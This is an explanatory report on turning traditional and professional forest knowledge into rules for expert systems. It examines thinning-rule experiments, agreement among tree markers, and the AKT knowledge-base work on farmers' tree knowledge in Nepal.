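# Encoding traditional and professional forest knowledge as rules for automated decision systems, and what is lost

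## What is traditional and professional forest knowledge, and what is a rule system?

Forest knowledge, broadly, is what people know about trees, soils, animals and weather from living or working in a forest. Much of it is not recorded in inventories, maps or satellite data. A farmer in the hills of Nepal knows which trees will cause soil to wash off a terrace, and a forester knows which tree in a crowded stand should be felled. Since the 1980s, researchers have tried to write such knowledge as explicit rules of the form IF these conditions hold THEN conclude or do this. A computer can then apply the rules when someone has to choose trees for felling, diagnose a pest or plan land use. Computer scientists call a program that applies rules this way an expert system. A program whose output takes effect without a person deciding is usually called an automated decision system.

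### Traditional, local and professional knowledge

*Rediscovery of Traditional Ecological Knowledge as Adaptive Management* (Berkes, Colding and Folke, 2000) defines traditional ecological knowledge (TEK) as "a cumulative body of knowledge, practice, and belief" about how living beings, including humans, relate to one another and to their environment. TEK changes by adaptation and passes from one generation to the next through culture. The definition is deliberately broad, so a collection of facts about plants leaves out the practice and belief that are also part of TEK.

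Fikret Berkes, the first of the three, sorts TEK into four levels, which the paper draws as nested ellipses. The innermost level is local knowledge of land, plants and animals, for example that alder fixes nitrogen which neighbouring conifers can use. Indigenous-inspired forestry on the northern coast of British Columbia draws on this fact in maintaining mixed stands. The second level is the management system, the practice that applies such knowledge. One example is milpa, the shifting cultivation of tropical Mexico, in which farmers grow food crops on a plot for one to three years while the forest is already growing back. The regrowth then supplies firewood, building timber, dyes and medicine over about thirty years. The third level is social institutions, meaning the rules a community enforces. In precolonial Ara, a Yoruba community in Nigeria, taboos forbade the use of certain forests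 and trees, and senior hunters still act as custodians of the sacred areas. The outermost level is worldview. People in Ara believed that spirits occupied those trees, and Berkes and colleagues find a more general outlook in many traditional societies, a "community of beings" in which humans are one part of an interacting set of living things.

Some of this knowledge already looks much like a computer program. Berkes and colleagues cite a description of milpa as a "cultural script" with routine steps, alternative subroutines, decision nodes and room for experiment. The taboo also has the form of a rule, but its force comes from the people who uphold it and the belief behind it. Berkes and colleagues acknowledge that their diagram hides the feedbacks between levels, especially the close tie between management systems and institutions. They also caution that not all traditional practice is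 ecologically wise, and that some New Guinea groups with detailed knowledge of their plants and animals have put heavy pressure on both. A rule therefore still needs testing, even if it has a long history.

Traditional forest knowledge includes rules. In a background paper on the subject, the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity (1996), a UN treaty, listed the linked parts of this knowledge as information about a particular forest, rules for using it, relationships among its users, technologies, and a view of the world that makes sense of all these. The secretariat reported, for example, that a community in the Niger Delta devised a cycle in which certain trees are logged for three years and rested for nine. But it concluded that most traditional forest knowledge "cannot usefully be digitised", because a database loses the understandings implicit in the narratives that carry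 it. The secretariat was thinking of the databases of 1996, and a store of records differs from a store of rules that a program can reason with. Its conclusion therefore doesn't settle whether this knowledge can usefully be encoded as rules, but any attempt to do so has to answer its objection.

Local knowledge is a related but distinct idea. Sinclair and Joshi, in *Taking Local Knowledge About Trees Seriously*, use the term for what people in a place know from their own observation and experience, whether or not it is specific to their culture. The distinction is useful because hill farmers in Nepal and Kenya judge tree fodder by remarkably similar criteria despite their different cultures. Both groups farm steep land and keep cattle, and they judge fodder by its effect on the whole animal, whereas a nutritionist analyses its constituents in a laboratory.

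In *Local ecological knowledge in natural resource management*, Joshi, Arévalo and colleagues (2004) objected to the word "traditional" because it suggests something old and pristine. Their counterexample is the "jungle rubber" of Indonesia. Smallholders there grow a South American tree that colonial governments introduced about a century ago. They tap it with techniques partly taken from the plantations and let secondary forest grow up around it, which was their own innovation. Joshi and colleagues also argue that an interviewer can usually separate farmers' ecological knowledge from their religious and moral beliefs. They admit that this is controversial, particularly among anthropologists, and Berkes's nested levels suggest the opposite. If the ecological knowledge can be separated cleanly, a rule writer can encode it and leave out the beliefs without much damage to either.

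Professional forestry knowledge is the judgement of trained foresters, learned partly from study and partly from years in the forest. Forestry became a discipline in eighteenth-century Europe, amid worries about timber supply. UNH Extension's *The Art and Science of Forestry in The Granite State* uses the "art of forestry" to mean how foresters and landowners decide on a course of action that suits a given site, or, in a phrase borrowed from the forestry professor Ralph Nyland, "what happens between your ears". *What does it mean to be a silviculturist* defends the same mixture of art and science against a proposal to recast silviculture, the tending of forest stands, as science alone. Foresters also have an influence that villagers seldom do. According to Halla (2026), in *Forest professionals' relationship with the forest*, they have traditionally played a central part in shaping how people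 understand and manage forests, though others increasingly contest that role.

Computer models already draw on this professional experience. *Putting Experts to the Test* (2012), from the International Union of Forest Research Organizations (IUFRO), includes a photograph of foresters at a workshop in Ontario describing from experience how one kind of boreal forest gives way to another. Modellers wanted these descriptions to set up a simulation of the landscape.

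The three kinds of knowledge overlap, and one person may hold all of them. Each comes from long observation of particular places and from learning by doing. Berkes and colleagues report that young James Bay Cree in subarctic Canada learn bush skills by apprenticeship, and that how well they learn depends on how much time their families spend on the land. New foresters learn much of their craft by walking stands with older foresters.

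### What people can say, and whether they know why

Knowledge is explicit when its holder can put it into words well enough for a stranger to use it, and tacit when it shows in what a person does but the person cannot fully put it into words. A forester may be able to give the spacing she aims for in metres but not explain why she spared one tree and marked its neighbour. Joshi and colleagues build this contrast into their terms by using "understanding" for what a person holds, whether or not the person can articulate it, and "knowledge" only for the part an interviewer can record. This is convenient for filling a database, but it excludes tacit skill before the first interview. Philosophers disagree about whether any skill is impossible to put into words in principle, but in practice rule writers still encounter skills that people cannot fully explain.

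Explicit knowledge may come with or without reasons. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually works, whether or not its user knows why. The Niger Delta cycle of three years' logging and nine years' rest is an example. The people who devised it may understand why nine years is enough, but someone who receives only the rule cannot tell whether nine years would also suit a slower-growing species, or the same species after a run of dry seasons. Sinclair and Joshi make the general point that nobody knows how widely an unexplained rule of thumb applies.

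Explanatory knowledge is knowledge of causes, and people can reason from it in new situations. Farmers in the eastern hills of Nepal use the word *tapkan* for what a tree's canopy does to falling rain. They know that large leaves gather water into large drops, which splash soil away where they land. A farmer who understands this can predict that an unfamiliar tree with large leaves will disturb the soil beneath it. Hydrologists disputed the link between leaf size and drop size until a few years before Sinclair and Joshi wrote. In a random sample of 221 farmers, over 90 per cent mentioned leaf size as a factor, while fewer than 10 per cent mentioned the angle at which leaves hang, because only a few uncommon trees have drooping leaves. People's explanations are therefore largely limited to what they have experienced of the trees. Joshi and colleagues conclude that research has not supported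 the common assumption that rural people's knowledge consists only of rules of thumb.

### How an expert system reasons

*Trustworthy human-centric based Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Cabrera, Cruz and colleagues, 2024) lists three parts of an expert system. The knowledge base stores what the experts know. The inference engine is the program that applies this knowledge to a case. The user interface takes in questions and facts and displays the result. In the classic design, the rules are stored in the knowledge base with the facts, and the engine contains only the general procedure for using them.

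This separation lets engineers reuse an engine with new rules. Feigenbaum (1977) gives a medical example in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*. His group at Stanford had a program, MYCIN, that diagnosed infections. The engineers kept its engine but replaced its rules about infectious disease with 55 rules about lung function, creating a new system called PUFF. On 150 cases not used in writing the rules, PUFF agreed with the human expert between roughly 90 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and on how exact a match the comparison required.

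A toy example shows the engine at work. The following three rules are a simplified version of the *tapkan* reasoning:

- Rule 1: IF a tree has large leaves, THEN large drops fall from its crown.
- Rule 2: IF large drops fall from the crown AND the tree is tall, THEN the drops hit the ground hard.
- Rule 3: IF the drops hit the ground hard AND the tree stands at the edge of a crop terrace, THEN expect splash erosion on the terrace.

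Forward reasoning starts from facts. Suppose a user records that a tree has large leaves, is tall and stands at the edge of a terrace. The engine looks for rules whose conditions all hold and finds only rule 1, so it adds "large drops fall from the crown" to its list of facts. That fact satisfies rule 2, which adds "the drops hit the ground hard". Rule 3 then applies and gives the warning about erosion. No rule can add anything more, so the engine stops.

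Backward reasoning starts from the user's question, in this case whether the tree will cause splash erosion on the terrace. The engine searches for a rule that ends in that conclusion, finds rule 3, and tries to establish its two conditions. Whether the drops hit hard is not on record, but rule 2 can establish it, so the engine turns to the conditions of rule 2 and, through them, the condition of rule 1. No rule concludes anything about leaf size, so the program has to ask the user whether the tree has large leaves. If the answer is yes, it goes on to ask about height and position. If the answer is no, these rules can no longer support the warning, and the remaining questions are unnecessary.

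MYCIN and PUFF both work backwards, which suits a consultation because the program requests only the facts that bear on the question. The chain of rules also serves as an explanation. A MYCIN user could type "why" in reply to a question to see the rule that prompted it, or "how" to see what had led to an earlier conclusion. With the three rules above, a farmer who asked why the tree's height mattered would see rule 2 and could dispute it.

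### The contrast with models fitted to data

An algorithm builds a data-driven model by adjusting it until its outputs fit recorded examples, so nobody has to write the connection between conditions and conclusion by hand. Džeroski describes two older cases from Slovenia in *Artificial Intelligence and Forestry*. To map forest height and density across the Karst region, researchers took laser measurements from a small patch of forest, fitted a model that predicted those measurements from satellite images, and applied it to the whole area. To predict outbreaks of fire in the same region, they assembled 1,439 examples, each with 159 attributes such as land use, weather and infrastructure. About half the examples were places and times where fires had occurred, and the rest were random points well away from any fire.

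The fire work also produced readable rules, in which railways and human activity were important. Both approaches can therefore produce IF-THEN rules, but they differ in whether a rule came from a person's account or from a pattern in records. A classic expert system does not learn, and Cabrera and colleagues warn that it may behave erratically in cases its knowledge base does not cover. A data-driven model can be updated with new records, but it is limited to what people have recorded.

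Farmers in Nepal plant *Ficus roxburghii*, a tree with very large leaves, at the edges of their crop terraces. Sinclair and Joshi found that the farmers know the tree causes erosion and accept it because the leaves make valuable fodder. A model fitted to records of where farmers plant trees would predict this planting well but contain nothing about erosion. The three rules above cover the erosion but not the fodder, so they would lead a naive user to advise against the tree. To match what the farmers do, the rule writer also has to learn about the fodder by asking them, because watching them plant would not reveal the trade-off.

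### Why the asking became the bottleneck

Feigenbaum wrote in 1977 that acquiring knowledge of the subject "was the bottleneck problem" in building useful systems of this kind, and "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" became a standard phrase. This was partly because developers could reuse an engine built for infections on lung disease by replacing its rules. They no longer had to start the programming afresh for each subject, but they still had to gather the knowledge.

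People hold the other part. Feigenbaum thought most expert knowledge was heuristic, made up of good guesses and good practice that no textbook recorded, and that experts kept it private because they were unable rather than unwilling to share it. The expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing". His remedy was a second person, the knowledge engineer, who works through many specific problems with the expert, turns the answers into rules, runs the rules on further cases and brings back the failures. The lung specialist behind PUFF was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated to see wrong diagnoses follow logically from rules already in the system.

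That project still went quickly, taking under 50 hours of the expert's time and less than 20 person-weeks of engineering. But its subject was narrow, and most of its inputs were instrument readings. Forest knowledge has fewer of these advantages. It often depends on how things look and feel, the results of a decision may take decades to appear, and a community may have reasons not to tell outsiders what it knows.

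The question of what encoding can preserve therefore divides into three. Can the knowledge be stated at all, by the people who hold it or by someone working with them? Does the statement perform, meaning that a program using it reaches the same decisions as its source would, people in the field can read and correct it, and it keeps working as the forest changes? What does the statement leave out, even when it performs? Answering yes to one question does not settle the next. Foresters may sincerely state rules for choosing which trees to fell in a thinning and then choose differently in the stand. A program that marks the sacred groves of Ara as closed to felling could match the old taboo in every case and still leave out the hunter who guards the trees and the spirit in them.

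## How well can rules reproduce a forester's choice of trees?

Thinning lets researchers compare what foresters say with what they do fairly directly, because each decision can be seen in whether a tree was felled or left standing. A researcher can compare the trees a program selects for felling with those a forester felled, and count the matches. Daume and Robertson (2000), in *A Heuristic Approach to Modelling Thinnings*, did this for one forester who had thinned two mixed stands of beech and spruce. Their rules selected a little over half of the forester's trees. The match seems poor, though how poor depends on how often foresters agree with one another and how often a single forester would make the same choices again.

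### Copying the reasoning as well as the result

Forecasting the growth of a managed forest requires a model of thinning, since the future stand depends on which trees people remove. Older thinning models were designed to reproduce the result, usually described for the whole stand by a measure such as the distribution of trunk diameters. Daume and Robertson thought this target was too weak. A model can reproduce the diameter distribution without choosing the trees a forester would, and a match in diameters means little unless the forester's purpose was to remove trees of certain diameters.

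They also doubted that the older procedures resembled anything a forester does. Nagel's 1996 model drew trees at random from a diameter class until it had removed the required number. Kahn's 1995 model gave every tree in the stand an urgency score, felled the highest-scoring tree and repeated the process. A forester in the stand cannot rank every tree in it, and a tree at the far end has little bearing on the one in front of her. Some models relied on competition indices that nobody calculates in the field. Most also required the number of trees to remove as an input, although a user would want the model to work that out.

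Daume and Robertson therefore limited their program to what a forester can see or estimate: a tree's position, species, diameter, vigour and quality, and its distance from its neighbours. They treated a thinning as a long series of small decisions, each made with the information at hand. They reasoned that a program with the forester's information and procedure would choose the same trees, without anyone having to aim for a particular diameter distribution.

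Their example is a selective thinning. Someone has already chosen the "elite trees", which the thinning is meant to favour, and the forester now removes neighbours that hold them back. The program needs three types of rule for this. *Focus* rules direct it to the next elite tree and every neighbour within three times the radius of that tree's crown. *Select* rules identify candidates for felling. A neighbour becomes a candidate if it competes with the elite tree and there is no objection to removing it, such as its being an elite tree itself or belonging to a scarce species. *Goal check* rules determine the final choice, for instance the candidate whose crown overlaps the elite tree's crown the most. The program repeats this for each elite tree in the stand.

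### Finding the competitors of one tree

The select rules depend on a definition of "competitor". Daume and Robertson offer a simple one that amounts to IF X is an elite tree AND the crown of Y overlaps the crown of X AND that overlap exceeds 1/4, THEN Y competes with X. The program replaces X and Y with particular trees. In their worked example, tree 1 is an elite tree with three neighbours. Tree 2 overlaps its crown by 1/5, tree 3 by 1/3 and tree 4 by 1/2.

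They wrote the rules in Prolog, a programming language based on formal logic, with a built-in search procedure. Like MYCIN, Prolog works backwards from a question. Suppose the user asks which trees compete with tree 1. The program finds the competitor rule, substitutes tree 1 for X and confirms from the stored facts that tree 1 is an elite tree. It then looks for a crown that overlaps tree 1's crown. It finds tree 2's first, so it substitutes tree 2 for Y and checks the last condition. The overlap is 1/5, which is less than 1/4, so the attempt fails.

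The program then backtracks, returning to its last choice and trying the next option. It drops tree 2 and tries tree 3. An overlap of 1/3 is enough, so it returns tree 3 as a competitor. If the user asks for more answers, it backtracks again and returns tree 4, which has an overlap of 1/2. Both trees are candidates for felling if nothing else protects them, and the goal check rule above would choose tree 4.

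The same search can also test the rules. Suppose the forester had felled tree 2. The developer could query whether tree 2 competes with tree 1 and trace the negative answer to the threshold of 1/4. Either this forester is stricter about crowding than the rule, or she felled the tree for a reason missing from the rules. Daume and Robertson built a small map display for this work that marks the forester's choice and the program's choice in each group of trees. They expected that reviewing it with the forester would make correcting the rules considerably faster.

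### The test in two stands

The first stand was 110 years old. For each tree, the records listed position, species, diameter, three-step grades for vigour and quality, and a five-step grade for its standing among its neighbours. The records had no crown measurements, so Daume and Robertson calculated crown radius from trunk diameter with a published formula. They wrote some rules after consulting the forester and others from their own knowledge of thinning. Then they adjusted thresholds and other parameters until the program's choices came closer to the forester's.

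The second stand was about 80 years old and had been thinned by the same forester. The finished rules were applied to it unchanged. The forester had felled 103 trees, and 54 of them (52 per cent) were among the 100 that the rules selected.

| | First stand | Second stand |
|---|---|---|
| Trees in the stand | 742 | 930 |
| Elite trees | 93 | 94 |
| Trees the forester felled | 90 | 103 |
| Trees the rules chose | 92 | 100 |
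| Share of the forester's trees that the rules also chose | 52% | 52% |
| Share expected from a random choice | 12–14% | 11–12% |

The last row shows how well random selection would do. A program that picked 92 of the 742 trees at random would pick about 12 per cent of the forester's trees. If it excluded the elite trees, it would be picking from 649, and the figure would rise to about 14 per cent. The same calculations for the second stand give 11 and 12 per cent. The rules therefore did about four times as well as chance. They also came within three trees of the forester's total in both stands, although the program had no target number.

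Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because anyone who knew the purpose of the thinning would look only at the neighbours of elite trees. In both stands the forester felled roughly one tree for every elite tree. If each elite tree had four plausible competitors and the forester felled one of them, picking one of the four at random would match the forester's choice 25 per cent of the time. Daume and Robertson report no such baseline. If it was roughly 25 per cent, the gap between that and 52 per cent would be a better measure of what the detailed rules added.

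The result from the second stand is more persuasive. Adjusting the thresholds in the first stand could have fitted the rules to the peculiarities of one thinning, but this is unlikely because the score held up in the second. However, the second stand was similar and had the same forester, so the test doesn't show how well the rules would work with another forester or in a different kind of stand, such as a young pine plantation.

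It is also unclear whether the rules reflect the forester's own reasoning. Daume and Robertson set out to model that reasoning but could score only the resulting list of trees, and different reasoning can lead to the same list. They concede that they could not verify that the rules correctly described what the forester knew, and could at best call them the most likely description.

### The same forester, twice

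In the first stand, the forester and the rules both selected about 47 trees. The forester felled another 43 that the rules did not select, and the rules selected 45 that the forester left standing. These differences are not necessarily all errors by the program, because a forester's own choices also vary. Daume and Robertson cite a 1995 thesis by M. Kahle at the University of Göttingen, in which one forester repeated the same thinning in the same stand and, on average, selected only 56 per cent of the trees chosen the first time.

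A figure of 52 per cent looks very good next to 56 per cent. The comparison is loose, because Kahle studied a stand of beech mixed with other broadleaved trees, where the choices may have been harder or easier than among beech and spruce. What the comparison implies also depends on why the forester's choices changed.

Daume and Robertson assume that the forester applied the same heuristics both times. If so, the two thinnings are alternative ways of doing the same job, and some of the 45 extra trees the rules chose may have been acceptable. Prolog suits this view because its backtracking can return several solutions to one question. But a forester who repeats a thinning may also overlook a tree, misjudge a crown from the wrong side or get tired, and then the differences are noise. Counting matching trees cannot distinguish between these explanations. It would help a lot to ask the forester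 to judge the disputed trees without saying which list each came from. Daume and Robertson could not consult the forester for their tests, and they call their own interpretation speculation.

A rule can agree with a forester more often than she agrees with herself, so 56 per cent is not a ceiling. Suppose every elite tree has two competitors, and the forester fells the larger one two times out of three and the smaller one otherwise. Two separate thinnings by her would then agree at any given elite tree (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9 of the time, or about 56 per cent. A rule that always took the larger competitor would match her 67 per cent of the time, because it would never depart from her usual preference. If her own departures were slips, the rule would even thin better than she does. So there may still be room to improve on 52 per cent, although probably nowhere near 100.

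Whether different selections are equally good depends partly on how the forest later develops, which researchers can simulate. Eberhard and Hasenauer (2021), in *Tree marking versus tree selection by harvester operator*, compared the choices of foresters and harvester drivers in Austrian stands of Norway spruce. According to the summary in Hedberg (2026), *Human Tree-Selection Behaviour in Continuous Cover Forestry*, the drivers also chose 70 per cent of the trees the foresters selected, and a growth model showed no difference between the two groups' selections after 50 simulated years. This supports the view that many disagreements over single trees hardly matter, but only for timber growth in spruce. Two selections that grow the same volume of wood may still differ in what they leave for birds and insects.

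### Different foresters, the same trees

Experiments since the 1990s have undermined the long-held assumption among foresters and researchers that people with the same training and instructions would mark nearly the same trees. Pommerening, Vítková and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Understanding Human Tree Selection Behaviour*, described agreement between participants as comparatively low, and a much larger British study followed three years later.

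Most of this work uses a marteloscope, a plot in which researchers have measured and numbered every tree. Participants walk through it separately and note the numbers of the trees they would fell. Pommerening, Pallarés Ramos and colleagues (2018), in *Rating experiments in forestry*, analysed 36 such experiments, each with 9 to 20 participants, on twelve plots across Britain. About 95 per cent of the participants worked for the state forestry service, in jobs from machine operator to forest manager. Usually the same group marked the same plot twice, once for a low thinning, which removes mainly the smaller trees, and once for a crown thinning, which removes larger trees that compete directly with the best ones.

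They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance. It is (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where p₀ is the share of decisions on which pairs of participants agree and pₑ is the share expected if they marked at random. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In Daume and Robertson's first stand, for example, the rules and the forester made the same decision on about 654 of the 742 trees, most of which both left standing, so p₀ is 0.88. Each marked only about 12 per cent of the stand, so random marking would produce agreement on 78 per cent of the trees. Kappa is therefore about 0.45, and the same calculation gives about 0.47 for the second stand.

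The British groups scored between 0.35 and 0.51 in low thinnings and, with one exception, between 0.01 and 0.28 in crown thinnings. Pommerening and colleagues call values from 0.33 to 0.50 fair and values below 0.10 poor, and no group reached 0.67, their threshold for substantial agreement. Daume and Robertson's rules therefore agreed with their forester about as well as British forestry staff agreed with one another in low thinnings, which are easier, and clearly better than the staff did in crown thinnings.

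That comparison somewhat favours the rules. The task in the beech and spruce stands resembles a crown thinning, but there someone had already chosen the elite trees. A person marking a crown thinning from scratch has to decide which trees are best and then which neighbours threaten them, and people can disagree at both steps. The rules covered only the second step. They had also been adjusted to match the one forester they were scored against, an advantage that no participant in the British groups had.

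Crown thinnings seem to have gone so badly because the method was new to many British forestry staff, who know low thinning well. The sizes of the trees they marked suggest that a good number of them reverted to low thinning. The exception was a group at Loch Ard in Scotland in 2015, which scored 0.44 in a crown thinning. It consisted mainly of contractors, and at least 70 per cent of its members were machine operators who did not normally select trees. Pommerening and colleagues suppose that these people took the instructions literally because they had no habits of their own to follow instead.

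In an Irish experiment, Vítková and colleagues (2016) had experts and novices mark the same forest before and after training in crown thinning. According to a summary by Pommerening and colleagues, the experts were unwilling to adopt the method and agreed with one another less after the training than before. The novices learned it and agreed with one another significantly more than the experts did. This is encouraging for attempts to write thinning down as rules, since people who simply follow the instructions can evidently apply them with some consistency. However, kappa measures only consistency, so a group could score 1 even if all its members marked the same wrong trees.

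Kotar, Andoljsek and Kolar (1996), in *The quality of selection of forest trees for felling*, found much closer agreement when a group of foresters repeated the marking that district foresters had done in Slovenian stands. The two sets of results corresponded by 81 to 86 per cent in number of trees and by 72 to 91 per cent in volume. Shared objectives and guidelines may explain part of this. The counting method may explain more, because such percentages rise steeply when they include trees that both parties left unmarked. Daume and Robertson's rules agreed with their forester on 88 and 90 per cent of trees when all standing trees were counted.

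The most recent figures are also low. Hedberg reanalysed a 2023 exercise in which six groups of forestry students marked trees for felling or for permanent retention as habitat. The one-hectare plot, near Brno in the Czech Republic, held 357 trees, mostly beech. Agreement between the groups (kappa) was 0.15 for the trees to fell and 0.09 for the habitat trees, and it dropped to 0.07 when Hedberg added a trainer's choices. Hedberg concludes that low agreement is inherent in continuous cover forestry, which manages forests without large clear-cuts, and is not a deficiency, because several courses of action can be valid.

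The exercise only weakly supports so general a claim. The organisers had told one group to choose 5 habitat trees and another to choose 30, so the lists could not have matched well whatever the students thought. The groups also seem to have had different goals. One strongly preferred to fell large trees, and Hedberg suspects that it was aiming for profit, since the organisers ranked the groups on economic as well as ecological results.

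Agreement on individual trees may be the wrong measure of how well a rule reproduces a forester's choices. Spinelli and colleagues (2016) had people from different forestry professions mark mixed woodland in northern Italy. According to Pommerening and colleagues, the professions did not differ significantly in how many trees or how much trunk area they marked, yet agreement on individual trees was very low. Pommerening and colleagues ask whether exact marking is necessary or following the general trend of the instructions is enough. They add that some variation between markers may spread the risk of a bad decision.

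Forestry machinery already works to this looser standard. In *Analysing the human–machine–forest interaction in cut‑to‑length harvesters*, Pohjala (2026) studied a laser-scanning assistant from the Finnish manufacturer Ponsse that helps harvester operators keep to a target density of remaining trees. Thinning quality met the Finnish recommendations on almost all plots, with or without the assistant. The assistant raised productivity by 1.0 to 1.2 per cent. Having someone mark the trees beforehand raised it by 2.7 to 2.8 per cent, which suggests roughly how much time a program could save an operator by choosing the trees itself. A strong case for automating the choice would have to rest more on better selections or a shortage of skilled people than on speed.

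### Whose judgement should the rules copy?

Daume and Robertson avoided this question by copying one forester. One forester's choices are likely to be consistent with each other, but the score then measures agreement with that forester. *TreeAgent* (2026) describes a program for a related task, which applies compiled expert rules to label bias in tree measurements. On 147 trees it scored 67.6 per cent on a measure that gives each type of label equal weight, against 36.2 per cent for a model fitted to data. Because a single expert labelled each tree, the paper treats the score as agreement with one expert, not as a measure of correctness. It recommends collecting several independent labels per tree, which would show how far experts agree.

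The most experienced person isn't necessarily the best source for the rules. In the Irish experiment, experience made people worse at the new method. A rule writer who asked the most senior foresters how to do crown thinning might have ended up with rules for low thinning. Experience can help with other tasks. In work by Cosyns and colleagues (2018), which Hedberg reviews, silviculture trainers selected habitat trees more consistently than district foresters or students.

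Another option is to combine many people's choices. In *Democratising forest management* (2020), Pommerening, Brill and colleagues treated markers as voters and trees as candidates, using 50 British marteloscope experiments. Felling the trees with the most marks can let a narrow majority decide every tree, so they tried rules that political scientists have designed for proportional representation. Under the rule they call Jefferson, a marker's vote counts fully at first, for a half once one of that marker's trees has been selected, for a third after two, and so on.

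In a small example, three markers want to fell trees A, B and C, two others want to fell D and E, and the list has room for three trees. A plain count selects A, B and C with three votes each. The Jefferson rule also selects A first, but its three supporters' votes then count half, which leaves B with 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. D is selected next with two votes. That halves the votes for E to 1, so B takes the last place with 1.5. The final list is A, D and B, and the minority has one tree out of three.

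In the real experiments, the Jefferson list typically differed from the plain-count list by 5 trees in low thinnings and 9 in crown thinnings. The lists differed most where the markers disagreed most. Pommerening and colleagues see this as a safeguard in case the majority is wrong, particularly when nobody yet knows the best practice.

Giving each group of markers a proportional share of the choices can fail because trees often compete for the same space. Suppose two good beeches stand too close together. Half the markers would fell the left one to favour the right, and the other half would do the reverse. Either plan is sensible, but a list that gives both groups their share may fell both trees. Daume and Robertson's rules are less prone to this mistake because they choose each tree to fell for the benefit of a particular elite tree. Some Swiss forest managers use a slower method, in which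 several of them mark the same stand and then talk until they agree on one list. A rule writer would learn more from that discussion than from the vote, because people give reasons when they have to persuade one another.

### Shared rules and personal thresholds

Daume and Robertson handle disagreement between foresters by dividing each rule into a generic part and a subjective part. Most foresters will accept that two trees compete only if their crowns overlap, so that part is generic. How much overlap is needed is subjective. In the example with tree 1, a threshold of 1/6 gives three competitors, 1/4 gives two, and 2/5 gives only tree 4. Foresters who set different thresholds can still share the same rule, so a developer could reuse the generic rules with a new forester and ask only for the thresholds, or estimate them from that forester's past thinnings.

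This works well when people differ in degree. Even then the division needs care, because people make choices without noticing when they word a rule. *TreeAgent* found that one expert's instruction had several plausible readings (for example, a tolerance could mean "less than" or "less than or equal to"), and that the program's behaviour depended on which reading was used.

Rules reproduce the choice of trees less well when people want different things from the forest. In another study that Hedberg reviews, Cosyns and colleagues (2019) had foresters and conservationists choose trees to retain for habitat. The conservationists kept almost exclusively large oaks, at a high cost in timber income, while the foresters also kept a notable number of small hornbeams. Adjusting a crown threshold would not reconcile these choices, because the two groups disagree about what a habitat tree is and what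 is worth giving up for one. In Daume and Robertson's scheme, this means they have different goal check rules.

An adjusted threshold may also represent something other than the forester's opinion. Daume and Robertson did not distinguish between species in their rules, although they thought a forester would probably treat two competing beeches differently from a beech and a spruce. If so, the single threshold that gave the best match would be a compromise between several real ones, and it would also reflect errors in the estimated crowns. Separate rules for each pairing of species would be more faithful, but two species make three possible pairings, four make ten and six make twenty-one, and somebody has to elicit each threshold or estimate it from a limited number of felled trees.

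Some of the forester's reasons depended on facts missing from the stand data, so no rule could reproduce them. Daume and Robertson give the example of a rare bird nesting in the crown of a tree that would otherwise be felled. The forester sees the nest and spares the tree, but the program selects it because the data have no entry for nests. Any forester could state the missing rule, but the program could apply it only if somebody had checked the crowns of all 742 trees, whereas a forester only has to notice a nest when there is one.

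## How is community knowledge about trees turned into a formal knowledge base?

Daume and Robertson could check their rules against a list of felled trees, but no such record exists for most of what farmers know about trees. One farmer may know why a certain tree harms the crop beneath it, her neighbours may know other parts of the explanation, and all of this knowledge is expressed in conversation. In the early 1990s, researchers at Bangor in Wales and at Edinburgh devised a way to write such explanations down so that a computer could reason with them. Walker (1994), in *A knowledge-based systems approach to agroforestry research and extension*, describes the method, its trials and many of its failures.

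The group's main product was a program called the Agroforestry Knowledge Toolkit, or AKT. Agroforestry means growing trees together with crops or livestock. Walker intended AKT to give researchers, and the extension workers who advise farmers, a record of what a community knows and where that knowledge has gaps. It was not meant to make decisions for farmers.

### Two early trials

Walker's first trial reworked a study by Gladwin (1980), who had asked why maize farmers in a Mexican village did not follow official advice to fertilise their crop twice. Gladwin explained their choices with a decision tree of four questions. Is fertilising twice more profitable than fertilising once? Is there a risk of losing the plants? Is there a risk of losing the money spent on fertiliser? Does the farmer have the cash or credit? The decision tree correctly predicted the choices of 97 per cent of a small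 sample of farmers.

Gladwin's final decision tree did not explain the farmers' decisions. Fertiliser is useless to a plant if the soil is too dry to dissolve it, and how dry the soil gets depends on the soil type and the rain. Gladwin had collected this information and used it to work out what was profitable on each soil, but left it out of the tree. As a result, nobody could use the tree to work out the effects of an unusual season or of a mistake in one of the facts.

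Walker restored the missing layer as rules, such as IF the rain in a month is light AND the soil holds water well, THEN the soil is moderately humid that month. A user could then ask about a particular month and soil. Writing the rules also exposed ambiguities and omissions in Gladwin's account, which Walker considered careful.

The second trial was LOCUS ("local understanding"), a program about fodder trees on hill farms in western Nepal. Its content came from informal interviews with staff at an agricultural centre, not with farmers. LOCUS stored both heuristics and causal links, and could reason with either. If a user reports too little rice, the program can search its heuristics for a rule that mentions this problem. It finds the rule "IF there is too little rice AND pests in the rice have increased AND the tree canopy is heavy, THEN remove trees". It can also search its causal links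 for an action that leads to more rice. This gives the same advice, because removing trees reduces pests and fewer pests mean more rice.

The two routes to it are quite different, however, and Walker concluded that neither could be said to represent how farmers reason. Daume and Robertson had the same difficulty with their forester. After coming to that view, Walker treated automated reasoning as a way to explore what farmers know and what follows from it.

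LOCUS could also produce conflicting output. In one session that Walker reproduces, the user has too little rice, declining soil fertility and underfed cattle. The program suggests planting trees, then lists a fall in rice production among the undesirable consequences. The heuristic is presumably based on the fodder and better soil that trees provide, while the causal links trace the effect of shade. The links also include opposing effects, since shade increases pests but suppresses weeds. They give the direction of each effect but not its size, so they cannot show which is larger.

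### From an interview to single statements

Building a knowledge base in AKT starts with choosing whom to interview. Balaram Thapa, who built the most complete of the early ones in the hills of Nepal, began by surveying 60 heads of household and taking an inventory of the trees on 30 of their farms. Thapa then interviewed 40 farmers four times each, chosen at random from groups that differed in gender, ethnicity and altitude. Interviews in this work typically lasted 45 minutes to an hour, and the interviewer planned to cover three to five issues, mostly points that earlier conversations had left open.

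The researcher then breaks the recording into what Walker calls statements of fact, the smallest units that are useful for reasoning on their own. "Rainfall is low" is too small because nothing follows from it, and "Bananas and apples are types of fruit" is too big because it makes two claims. The word "fact" means only that the informant believes the statement.

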